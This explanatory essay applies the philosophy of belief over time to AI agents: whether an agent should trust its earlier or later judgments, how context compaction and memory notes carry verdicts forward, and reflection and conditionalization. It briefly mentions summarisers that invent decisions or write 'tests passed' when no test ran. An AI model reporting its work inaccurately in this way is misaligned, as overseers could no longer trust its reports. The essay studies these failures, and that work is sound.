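# How Much Should an AI System Defer to Its Own Earlier Judgments?

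## What is an AI system's "earlier judgment", and what would deferring to it mean?

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using only what it learned in training and the text it receives, which is called its context. In a long conversation, or when the model works as an agent that opens files, runs programs and plans its next step, much of the context is text the model wrote itself. Some of that text states conclusions. Philosophers have long asked how far a thinker should rely on its own past conclusions, and with language models, researchers can now also study the question experimentally.

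Suppose a company has an agent move a large code base onto new servers. At step 3, the agent reads an installation script and writes that it is safe to run. At step 53, it needs to run the script with administrator rights. The agent's earlier judgment is still in its context, but the text of the script may be gone. The agent can rely on that judgment, reread the whole script, or check only the lines that need administrator rights.

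### How an earlier conclusion comes back

The weights do not change between one request and the next, so anything that carries over has to return as input. The simplest route is the conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, has the application append each of the model's responses to the next request. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same loop for the Claude models, with earlier turns returned in full. The transcript preserves the model's exact wording but not how close the call was, unless the model also wrote down its doubts. If the model had a 60% chance of writing "safe" and a 40% chance of writing "unsafe", the transcript shows only the word it wrote.

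A conclusion can also return as a step in written reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer, and within a single answer each step can build on the ones before it. Systems differ in whether they keep this reasoning between turns. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, visible answers carry over but the reasoning does not, although OpenAI advises developers to pass the reasoning back when the model is in the middle of using tools. Recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, while older ones removed it. But according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, if an application switches models partway through a conversation and the new model cannot read the old one's reasoning, the system drops that reasoning. The new model would then see the earlier verdict on the script without the argument for it.

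The evidence for a judgment can be removed while the judgment stays in context. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears the oldest tool results, including file contents, once the context grows past a threshold, and replaces each with a placeholder. The rationale is that the model has already processed them. This is reasonable, but it produces almost exactly the situation at step 53.

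Compaction goes further and replaces a long history with a shorter summary so the model can continue working. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model writes the summary itself, and the developer can choose to keep the last few turns word for word. OpenAI offers a version that carries state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item, so a developer cannot check what happened to the verdict on the script. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs keep the same things. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that summarising a history that already contains a summary loses even more. An agent that has to remember a long enough series of coin tosses under a fixed budget is certain to lose some of them.

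A summary can also contain judgments that nobody made earlier. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the compaction instructions of 29 agent systems and found that 21 of them included a request for decisions or next steps. They then checked 26,881 entries from one widely used summariser against the tool outputs and the previous summary. Only 3.4% of the entries recording exact identifiers lacked a source, compared with 67.7% of the entries listing work still to do. Both figures are upper bounds because the automatic judge was strict. Most of the unsupported plans and decisions did not persist from one summary to the next, because the summariser made up new ones each time. An agent that reads "remaining step: run the script" cannot tell whether it made that decision earlier in the task or the summariser added it.

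Finally, an earlier judgment may be a saved note. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model writes files that outlast the session and reads them at the start of the next one. For software projects, Anthropic recommends that each new session restore the state of the work from its notes "without re-exploring the code base or retracing earlier decisions". The notes contain only what the model thought worth keeping, and the conversation around them is gone. However, Anthropic also advises marking a feature complete only after an end-to-end test, so a note that a feature is complete should rest on more than the model's impression.

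On most of these routes, the model can also work the answer out again. If the script is still on the disk, the model can reread it with one command. An application can even start a fresh run that includes the script and the question but not the earlier verdict, whereas people can't remove their own past opinions in this way. An agent therefore seldom has to rely on its old conclusion, except when it depends on facts that can't be observed again, such as the result of a coin toss or the contents of a web page that has since changed. Relying on the old conclusion does save time and money, and sometimes it is the better choice, since the first look may have been more careful.

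### Credence, deference and higher-order evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Let H be the claim that the script is safe and E the observation that it contacts no outside server. Before looking, the agent has credence 0.5 in H, 0.5 in E, and 0.45 in both together, so its credence in H given E is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The agent then looks and learns E. Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E, the agent's new credence in H should equal its old credence in H given E. Under this rule, the agent should raise its credence in H from 0.5 to 0.9.

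This rule already relies on an earlier judgment. The 0.9 was the agent's view, before learning E, of how strongly E would support H, and conditionalization keeps that view unchanged. An agent that learns E, reconsiders what E shows, and settles on 0.7 has broken the rule, even if 0.7 is the better number. Much of the philosophical dispute about belief over time is about whether breaking the rule in this way is a fault.

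To defer to a judgment is to adopt it, or move towards it, because of who made it or how it was formed. An agent that reopens the script and again finds it safe agrees with the earlier verdict but doesn't defer to it. An agent defers in part if a quick second look leaves it 0.6 confident that the script is safe, and it then moves up to 0.8 after seeing the verdict from step 3.

How much the verdict should move the agent depends on how reliable its inspections are. Suppose that inspections like the one at step 3 clear 95% of safe scripts and 20% of harmful ones. If the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the script is safe and knows only that the inspection ended in "safe", conditionalization gives 0.475/(0.475 + 0.1), or about 0.83. Now suppose the agent discovers that it wrongly cleared several scripts in an unrelated project, and raises its estimate of the share of harmful scripts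 it clears from 20% to 60%. The same verdict then gives only 0.475/(0.475 + 0.3), or about 0.61. The discovery is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound rather than about the question itself, in this case whether the script is safe.

### Whether a language model has credences at all

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that whether norms of rationality apply to a language model depends on its training. Such norms apply to a person, who violates them by holding contradictory beliefs, but not to a toaster. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false. A model trained only to continue text has internal states that succeed when they predict the text, whether or not the states are true, so on this view it has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers adds truth as a second standard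 for those states, and then they can be beliefs.

To get from belief to credence, Hofweber and colleagues look at how likely the model is to answer yes when asked whether *p* is the case. They add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, *as(p)*, and of all the ways of dissenting, *ds(p)*, and ignore evasions:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

This definition doesn't require a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1, but there is an argument from accuracy that they ought to. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. Its score is the sum of each credence's squared distance from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The model scores 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 if *p* is true and 0.65 if *p* is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, score 0.405 and 0.605. These scores are lower in both cases, so if the goal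 is accuracy, there is no reason to keep the incoherent pair.

That covers credences held at one time. Change over time matters more at step 53, and Hofweber and colleagues concluded that norms for it, such as conditionalization, did not yet apply to language models because it was unclear what would count as evidence for one. Their examples of changed beliefs were retraining and direct editing of the weights, both of which change a model from outside. This part of the argument is now dated, because agents receive information as they work. When an agent opens a script and finds a line that deletes the user's files, it can respond to that information in its next output, which seems to be enough for the information to count as evidence.

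A different objection is that models' confidence scores do not guide what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, elicited confidences from seven models on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed each model the market's odds and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model bet on the side it favoured more than 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time. Seeing the odds might justify a smaller bet, but not a bet on the other side. GPT-4o and two Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly when the question was about a fair coin, so the task was not too hard for them. The models' use of a search tool, and their reactions when a user told them they were wrong, also matched their confidence only loosely.

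Those models are old now, and later evidence is more favorable. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave several models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's decisions from its probability statements and vice versa. For the most capable models, it could. Predictions put cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and simply asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models did much worse. Their thresholds for acting also shifted when the same decision was framed as a bet, which largely didn't happen with the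 strongest models. Pal and colleagues had found that good calibration did not guarantee consistent action, so these results don't justify trusting any single stated probability. But they do suggest that the gap Pal and colleagues found was partly due to weaker models.

Some philosophers require more than successful prediction to attribute belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), along with evidence that the credences models report can break the axioms of probability. The question of deference doesn't require such a demanding standard. From here on, a model's credence in a claim is the number that best predicts its answers and choices about that claim in a given context, and the probability it states is a fallible measurement of that number. This definition is neutral about what mental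 states, if any, the model has. Because it defines credence relative to a context, a model's credence may differ between step 3 and step 53, when the weights are the same but the text is different.

### Three things called "self-consistency"

Researchers use "self-consistency" for several properties, and a model can have some without the others. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any relation that should hold between a model's outputs on related inputs, such as giving the same answer whatever the user seems to believe. Three narrower properties matter for the script.

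In-context consistency is agreement between a model's earlier and later outputs in the same context. The agent is consistent in this sense if, at step 53, it repeats its judgment from step 3 that the script is safe, with step 3 still in its context.

Agreement across samples means that one model gives the same answer in separate runs that have no access to each other's output. If ten fresh runs inspect the script and nine clear it, that is some evidence that the script is safe, but less than nine different inspectors would provide, because all ten runs share the same weights and probably the same blind spots. Repetition within a context is even weaker evidence, because the later answer may copy the earlier one. Smolin and Wilder's data give an idea of the difference. They had two models produce five separate passages of reasoning about a case, then collected several probability estimates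 after each passage. About half of the variation among the estimates for a case depended on which passage the model had just read, so estimates that followed the same passage agreed partly because they shared its reasoning.

Another kind of agreement is whether a model accepts, as a judge, what it produced as a writer. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines this as the model, when writing, giving some probability to every answer it would accept as a judge and none to any other. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models on 491 concepts. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer the rewritten question. Some models answered the original question correctly and rewrote it properly, but then failed to pick "none of the above". In a medical setting,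 the models that agreed with themselves more also reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, since a model can apply the same wrong idea when writing and when judging.

### Evidence or commitment

An earlier judgment can matter in two ways, which arguments about deference often confuse. It can be evidence about what is true, as reliable as the process that produced it, and other evidence can outweigh it. The calculation that gave 0.83 treats the verdict on the script this way. Or it can be binding, meaning the agent should follow it because it was the agent's own decision, even if reconsidering would lead to a different one.

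An agent has some reason to stick to its earlier plans and conventions. If it chose a file-naming style at step 3, that choice can't be factually wrong, and switching at step 53 would leave the project in two styles. An agent that reopened every choice would also never finish. These reasons don't apply to whether the script is safe, because calling it safe at step 3 doesn't make it safe. But a saved line like "script checked, run it during setup" contains both a claim and a decision, so an agent that rightly sticks to its plan may accept the claim too.

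At least two agent systems treat a model's earlier judgments as evidence rather than instructions, but neither tells the model how much weight to give that evidence. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the model's notes to itself load at the start of every session and that the model treats them as context, not as enforced configuration. Min and Chen report that another agent system, Hermes, opens every compacted summary with a notice telling the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions".

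## Should an agent trust the judgment it expects to have later?

Suppose the agent moving the code base hasn't opened the installation script yet, but somehow learns that by tonight it will be 90% confident that the script is safe. How confident should it be now? The philosopher Bas van Fraassen answered in *Belief and the Will* (1984) that it should already be 90% confident. His reflection principle is that, supposing one will later have credence *r* in a claim, one's credence in it now should be *r*:

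$$P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r) = r$$

Agents hardly ever learn their later credences in advance, so they mostly apply the principle to suppositions. The agent considers each credence it might have tonight that the script is safe, and asks how likely the script would be to be safe if it had that credence. If it answers 0.7 for a credence of 0.9, it violates the principle, whatever it believes tonight.

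Spohn (2023) reads the reflection principle as an instruction to treat one's later self as an expert. This is reasonable when the later self will have evidence that the present self lacks. It is much less reasonable when the later self will be forgetful, tired or drugged, and most of the counterexamples philosophers have given to the principle involve such cases.

A principle about trusting future judgments also matters for past ones, because the reason for it applies in both directions of time. One stage of an agent is an expert for another if it reasons better or has more evidence. That is usually the later stage, but at step 53, when the text of the script is no longer in the context, the agent is less informed about the script than it was at step 3. So if it had credence *r* at step 3, it should have credence *r* now, provided it has learned nothing relevant since. Suppose it was 95%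 confident at step 3, but would have been only 60% confident had it known about a bug report that it read at step 20. Then at step 53 it should be 60% confident, which is also what conditionalization requires. But a saved note will usually contain only the 95% figure.

### A series of fair bets that loses money

Van Fraassen originally argued for reflection using a Dutch strategy, a planned series of bets that each look fair to the agent at the time but together guarantee it a loss. Let H be the claim that a certain horse will win a race, and let E be the claim that tomorrow the agent will have credence 1/3 in H. Today the agent has credence 0.4 in E, and 0.3 in E together with not-H. Its credence in not-H given E is therefore 0.3/0.4 = 3/4, so its credence in H given E is 1/4, but the reflection principle requires 1/3.

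A bookmaker who knows all this sells the agent three bets today. The agent considers each bet fair because the price equals the payoff times the agent's credence that the bet will pay.

| Bet | Payoff | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Main bet | 1 if E is true and the horse loses | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |
| Refund bet | 3/4 if E is false | 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 |
| Side bet | 1/12 if E is true | 0.4 × 1/12 = 1/30 |

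The agent pays 47/60 in total, or about 0.783. If its credence in H tomorrow is anything other than 1/3, only the refund bet pays, so the agent gets 0.75 back and loses 1/30.

If the agent's credence in H is 1/3, the side bet pays 1/12. The main bet is now simply a bet that the horse will lose. The agent's credence in that is 2/3, so it regards 2/3 as a fair price, and the bookmaker buys the bet back for that amount. The agent has received 1/12 + 2/3 = 0.75 and has again lost 1/30 before the race starts.

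The loss comes from the main bet. Today the agent values this bet at 3/4 if E is true, but in that case it will sell the bet for 2/3. The difference is 1/12, and multiplying it by the 0.4 probability of E gives 1/30. If the agent's credence in H given E were above 1/3 instead of below it, the bookmaker would take the other side of each bet.

*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects that this argument works only if the bookmaker has infallible access to the agent's credences. Suppose E is true but the bookmaker fails to notice and doesn't buy back the main bet. The agent then ends up 0.30 ahead if the horse loses and 0.70 behind if it wins, which is a gamble rather than a sure loss. According to the same paper, the corresponding strategy against agents who don't conditionalize works without such access. Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, mentions another requirement,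 which goes back to Ian Hacking, that the agent announce its future odds today. If it announces its odds only as each bet comes up, the bookmaker can't plan the series.

These requirements are less far-fetched for a language model than for a person. A developer who can read a model's output probabilities and rerun the model on any text may know in advance, fairly accurately, what its later odds will be. But the output probabilities are only a measurement of the model's credence, so the developer could still be wrong.

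### An agent can't predict the direction of its own updates

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) stopped relying on bets because betting arguments assume a model of decision-making that is quite possibly too simple. He asked what would be wrong with a weather forecaster who violated reflection. The forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain at 6 p.m., then revises it for the 8 a.m. news using the overnight data and a manual of procedures. But the manual implies that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data come in. The evening forecast is normally the best available estimate of the morning one, and here the forecaster's own procedures show that it is not. Van Fraassen concluded that one's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to have later.

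He also gave a version for plain yes-or-no beliefs, which is easy to apply to agents that summarise their own work. Suppose an agent has narrowed a fault down to the script, the network or the disk, but its summary procedure always drops the disk. If the fault is in the disk, the agent will replace a true belief with a false one no matter what it observes. This is a design flaw whether or not anyone offers the agent a bet.

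The 1984 principle is stronger, because it also fixes where in the range the present credence should lie. An agent's credence in A is a sum over all the later credences *r* that it might have. Each term is the probability of ending up at *r* times the probability of A if it does:

$$P_{\text{now}}(A) = \sum_r P_{\text{now}}(P_{\text{later}}(A) = r)\; P_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) = r)$$

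By reflection, the last factor is just *r*, so

$$P_{\text{now}}(A) = \sum_r P_{\text{now}}(P_{\text{later}}(A) = r)\; r = E_{\text{now}}[P_{\text{later}}(A)]$$

This is the martingale property: the expected later credence equals the present one, so an agent cannot predict the direction of its own updates. (Huttegger uses the name for the reflection principle itself, from which this equation follows.)

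Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that the script is safe and expects to end at either 0.9 or 0.3. If *p* is its probability of ending at 0.9, then 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.6, so *p* = 0.5 and the agent must think the two outcomes equally likely. If it thought 0.9 was 80% likely, its expected later credence would be 0.78, so its current credence should already be higher than 0.6. "Direction" here means the average direction of change. An agent at 0.9 can think it 90% likely that it will rise to 0.99, as long as it also thinks it 10% likely that it will fall to 0.09.

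The martingale property is easy to satisfy. An agent that never updates satisfies it, since its later credence is certain to equal its present one. So does an agent whose credence that the script is safe is 0.6, and who tosses a fair coin and moves to 0.9 on heads and 0.3 on tails. The coin tosser violates reflection, because the script is no more likely to be safe after heads than after tails. Supposing that it ends at 0.9, its present credence that the script is safe should still be 0.6, but reflection requires 0.9. Updates with no predictable direction are therefore not necessarily good.

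Good updates make the agent more accurate. If we again score accuracy by squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, an agent at 0.6 expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it obeys reflection and expects to end at 0.9 or 0.3, its expected score is 0.09 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average. It therefore has a reason to inspect the script even though it can't predict which way its opinion will move. The agent that never updates stays at 0.24, and the coin tosser's expected score worsens to 0.33.

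### Is stating a credence more like a promise or a report?

Van Fraassen held agents to reflection even when they have reasons to distrust their future selves, because of his view of what people do when they state a credence. According to descriptivism, someone who says "I am 90% confident that the script is safe" is describing their own state of mind, much as they might report their temperature. According to van Fraassen's voluntarism, they are making a commitment, so the statement is more like a promise than a report. An engineer who promises to finish the migration by Friday and adds that they probably won't has undermined the promise. A voluntarist can make a similar complaint about the bettor at the races, who plans to have credence 1/3 tomorrow and already treats that number as wrong.

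In *Reflections on reflection*, Green and Hitchcock (1994) argued that the reflection principle, properly interpreted, is less counterintuitive than it looks, and that the well-known counterexamples then don't settle the matter. But they also argued that a descriptivist can account for the principle, and that voluntarism is not a particularly good basis for it.

One reason to agree with them about voluntarism is that committing to a credence does nothing to make it accurate, whereas a promise does give the engineer a reason to finish by Friday. Someone can also stand behind today's opinion while expecting tomorrow's to be a mistake. If a credence is instead a state that one can describe, reflection has a clear meaning, which is that the agent should treat its later credence like a reading from an instrument it believes to be well calibrated.

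The descriptive view also fits language models better, at least if a model's credence is the number that best predicts its answers and choices. A company may act on a model's stated 90% confidence as if the model had vouched for the script. Treating the number that way may affect who is to blame if the script deletes something, but it isn't evidence that the script is safe.

### Reflection and conditionalization

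Van Fraassen thought that reflection and conditionalization support each other because each implies the other. Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, argues that neither implies the other, and the example of the script and the outside server shows how one can hold without the other. The agent has credence 0.9 that the script is safe given that it contacts no outside server, and 0.1 given that it does, and the agent thinks the two cases equally likely. If the agent is certain that it will conditionalize, reflection holds. If it ends at 0.9, it must have learned that the script contacts no outside server, and its current credence given that fact is already 0.9.

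Now suppose the agent worries that it will misread the log. It thinks that if the script contacts a server, there is a 20% chance that it will overlook the connection and end at 0.9 anyway, and that this chance is the same whether or not the script is safe. Its probability of ending at 0.9 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and its probability of ending there with a safe script is 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.46. Given that it ends at 0.9, its credence that the script is safe is 0.46/0.6, or about 0.77, which violates reflection. But the worry may be groundless, and the agent may go on to read the log and conditionalize correctly.

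An agent can also satisfy reflection and then violate conditionalization. If it is certain today that it will conditionalize, its credences today satisfy reflection. Tomorrow it may still settle on 0.7 when conditionalizing would give 0.9, but today's credences will still have satisfied reflection.

One can connect the two principles by assuming that the agent knows its own credences and is certain how it will update. Weisberg considers these assumptions about introspection poor and concludes that the principles express two quite independent norms. The assumptions seem no better for a language model, because its stated probabilities are fallible measurements of its credences.

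Huttegger's defence of reflection is compatible with cases of self-doubt like the one about the log. Huttegger treats a Dutch strategy as a diagnosis of inconsistency, not as a requirement to remove the inconsistency at any cost. If the agent expects to sometimes misread the log, its violation of reflection is an accurate sign that it expects to update badly. It doesn't follow that the agent should raise its 0.77 to 0.9. But an agent can't violate reflection and also consider its own way of updating rational.

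Huttegger adds an argument based on accuracy rather than bets. Suppose the agent plans to rely on 0.9 whenever that is its later credence. It now expects the script to be safe in only 77% of those cases, so the expected squared error of 0.9 is about 0.197. Using 0.77 instead would reduce the expected error to about 0.179. The agent needs no new information to make this correction, only its later credence. More generally, of all the estimates an agent could form from its later credence alone, the one with the lowest expected squared error is its present credence in the claim given that later credence. If the later credence already equals that estimate, reflection holds. Huttegger shows that the result also holds for a large class of other error measures.

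This argument therefore supports changing the agent's plan rather than its present opinion of the script. Before the correction, the agent's expected later credence was 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, although its present credence was 0.5. If it decides to treat every 0.9 as 0.77, the expectation returns to 0.5 and reflection holds again.

In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) later connected the two principles without relying on introspection. An agent might move from its present credences to any of several others. The move could have come from conditionalizing on something, perhaps something the agent has no words for, if and only if the present credences are a weighted average of the possible later ones. The weights are the probabilities of learning each of these things. An agent at 0.6 that might move to 0.9 or 0.3 passes this test. If it might move only to 0.9 or 0.7, no possible evidence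 could explain the change. The test is useful for a system whose updates nobody can trace to a definite piece of evidence.

The same weights have to work for every claim. The coin tosser passes the test if an experimenter records only its credence that the script is safe, but fails if the experimenter also records its credence that the script is safe *and* the coin lands heads. That second credence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 today, and it will be 0.9 after heads and 0 after tails. Weights of one half give an average of 0.45, not 0.3. No other weights work for all its credences, so the change can't have come from learning.

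### Thinking longer without new evidence

A reasoning model may spend several pages on a mathematics problem without observing anything new. Huttegger's 2013 argument allows for this because it covers what the philosopher Brian Skyrms called black-box learning, in which the agent can't describe what it will learn. One example is an agent that is just going to think about some topic. But the argument uses ordinary probability theory, which has trouble explaining how thinking could change a credence at all.

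*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a digit of π. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under the laws of probability, a claim must be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so a perfectly coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, and has nothing left to learn by calculating. A real reasoner that hasn't done the calculation should have a credence of about 10% that the digit is a 7.

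Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day, while a slow process supplies it with theorems. Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner is called a logical inductor if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. This is weaker than requiring immunity to every Dutch book, because it allows some losses and ignores traders who would need too much computing power.

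Logical inductors have a version of the martingale property. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of sentences, one for each day, then over time the inductor's probability for the day's sentence gets arbitrarily close to the probability it expects to assign to that sentence on a specified later day. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains it, logical inductors don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction.

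They also have a form of self-trust that is close to reflection. Very roughly,

$$E_{\text{now}}(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A) > p) \gtrsim p$$

Even if the inductor currently finds a sentence unlikely, it assigns the sentence a probability of at least about 95% conditional on later assigning it a probability above 95%.

The word "roughly" matters because of sentences that refer to the inductor's own beliefs. Let A be the sentence "tomorrow I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 0.5, then A is false, and it should now give A a probability near 0. If it trusted its later self completely, it would give 0.5 instead. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by using a gradual threshold, so that later probabilities close to the threshold count in part. If the inductor supposes only that tomorrow's probability will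 be extremely close to 0.5, it gives A a probability of roughly 0.5. The inductor can trust its later self in general and still expect to do better on a paradoxical sentence like A.

The principle therefore extends to reasoning, and an agent that thinks longer without new evidence can coherently trust the result. But these theorems describe long-run behavior, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and they don't guarantee anything about a particular sentence on a particular day. The algorithm itself is impractical. More importantly, nobody has shown that training a language model makes it a logical inductor. A model's later answer may differ from its first guess because the extra reasoning corrected a mistake or because it introduced one.

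One can check whether a given model's updates are predictable. Suppose it gives each of 100 claims a credence of 0.6, reasons about them, and ends at 0.9 on 80 and 0.3 on the other 20. Its average credence rises from 0.6 to 0.78. If this happens on every new batch of similar claims, the rise is predictable, and the model violates the martingale property. The Martingale Score, a recent metric for language models, measures predictable updates of this general kind. One can't tell from the rise alone whether the first guesses or the reasoning is at fault. If 78 of the 100 claims turn out to be true, the first guesses were too low on average and the reasoning corrected them. If only 60 are true, the first guesses were right on average and the reasoning made the model overconfident.

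## When should an agent distrust its own later or earlier judgment?

An agent that obeys the reflection principle treats its later credence as a reading from a well-calibrated instrument, but sometimes the agent already knows that the reading will be off. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) sorts the known counterexamples to the principle into six types that differ in which assumption about the later self fails.

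### A drug, a dinner and two clocks

In a 1991 example from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain that they will take LSQ tonight is also certain that they will then be 99% confident that they can fly. The reflection principle therefore requires them to be 99% confident of it now.

This case violates the assumption that the later credence will be a sensible response to true evidence. LSQ could push the person's confidence beyond what the evidence supports, or it could produce a false experience, such as a voice from the clouds promising flight, to which the person then responds reasonably. Similarly, a persistent user may talk an AI agent into a conclusion without offering evidence, or a forged log may give it false evidence that it then reasons from correctly.

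William Talbott's example, also from 1991, involves ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. Someone is eating spaghetti and is sure of it. A year from now they will have forgotten this dinner and will remember only that they eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so they will be 10% confident that they ate it tonight. That will be a good estimate once they have forgotten, but it would be absurd to adopt it now, while they are eating. The assumption of perfect recall, that the agent never loses information, fails here. An agent that forgets can't be conditionalizing, because conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1.

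In a case from Frank Arntzenius, the memory survives but stops being good evidence. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace the memories of the journey with memories of mountains. A traveller on the mountain path is certain of the route and will keep true memories of it. But on arrival the traveller should be only 50% confident of having come through the mountains, because the memories would be the same either way. Compaction can put an agent in this position. If its summariser sometimes writes "tests passed" when no test ran, an agent that has just seen the tests pass should expect to be less sure of it after the next summary, even if the summary is correct.

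Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018) distinguishes perfect recall from synchrony, the assumption that an agent always knows what time it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday waking. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads. One answer is 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake up and has learned nothing. Another is 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads.

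If 1/3 is correct, Beauty can predict on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 1/3 on Monday however the coin lands, yet on Sunday it should be 1/2. That violates even the weak version of reflection, which only requires her present credence to lie within the range of her possible later ones. Halpern argues that asynchrony, more than forgetting, causes the problem, since the same puzzle arises for someone who forgets nothing but can't tell whether one round has passed or two. He also proves that for agents with perfect recall, the method that gives 1/2 always satisfies the weak version, whether or not they know the time. He counts this in favour of 1/2, though betting arguments support both answers.

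An example that Arntzenius credits to John Collins avoids the dispute over 1/2 and 1/3, because both methods give the same answer. A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly, but one is an hour ahead of the other, and the prisoner thinks each is equally likely to be right. At midnight the light will go out if a fair coin landed heads. Suppose it is really 11:30 p.m.

- If the slow clock is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is on. For all the prisoner knows, it is already 12:30, in which case the light would mean tails. Three equally likely possibilities remain and only one of them includes heads, so the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/3.
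- If the fast clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30. Midnight can't have passed yet, so the light is no evidence about the coin, and the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/2.

The prisoner's expected credence in heads at 11:30 is therefore 5/12, although the present credence is 1/2. The prisoner can predict the direction of the change without having forgotten anything or reasoned badly. Knowing the true time removes the problem. In Halpern's variant, the prisoner knows the time and is unsure only which clock controls the light. At 11:30 the light is on with probability 3/4, making the credence in heads 1/3, and off with probability 1/4, making it 1. The average is again 1/2. A language model knows the time only if something in its context indicates it, so an agent without timestamps can be in the prisoner's position.

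### Van Fraassen's reply

In 1995, van Fraassen responded to cases like the drug by arguing that either the later state is not really the agent's opinion, or the agent can still manage its opinions and should commit to doing so well. A person who will be dead or in a coma tomorrow will have no opinions then, so the reflection principle does not apply. Van Fraassen extended this to severe dysfunction, arguing that what someone says under hypnosis, or repeats because a torturer dictates it, is not that person's opinion.

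For the other half of the dilemma, he imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will have this deficiency for five years. The scientist should say that now that he knows this, he will change his mind about materialism only for good reasons, rather than predict his conversion as he might predict that his hair will turn grey. People who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains make a similar adjustment when the condition gets worse, by waiting for more pain before they expect rain.

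This is good advice for agents that can follow it, but an agent's resolution to be careful is only as reliable as its record of keeping such resolutions. Van Fraassen also dismissed the troublesome case of a person who is sure that ten drinks will make them overconfident. He considered it unrealistic, partly because drink sometimes has the opposite effect. This kind of foresight is quite realistic with language models, because developers can rerun the same conversation.

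Van Fraassen suggests that the person who has forgotten should later have a definite opinion about how often they ate a certain food but no opinion about any particular day. Reflection would then have no later credence of 10% to apply to. But this throws away useful information. An estimate of "about one chance in ten" would be more useful to a doctor tracing a case of food poisoning than no estimate.

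On the first half of the dilemma, every bad later state counts as no opinion. The reflection principle then risks being empty, because it covers only the later states that the agent would have deferred to anyway. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) calls this move a "strange recourse". The move also isn't available if a credence is the number that best predicts an agent's answers and choices. Someone on LSQ who steps off a roof has a high credence in that sense, and so does a model that recommends running a script after a user has insisted for an hour.

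The weak version of reflection doesn't help either. In the LSQ case the only possible later credence is 0.99, so the weak version still absurdly requires a current credence of 0.99. In milder cases it rules out very little, since an agent whose later credence could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95 satisfies it with any current credence in that range.

For agents with precise credences, the weak version isn't even weaker if it applies to the value of bets as well as to claims. Van Fraassen shows this with a bet that is off unless the agent's later credence in A is *r*. If the bet is on, it pays 1 − *r* if A is true and costs *r* if A is false. An agent that knows its own credence will later value this bet at zero in every case, because the bet will be either off or exactly fair. The range of possible later values is then just zero, so the agent must value the bet at zero now:

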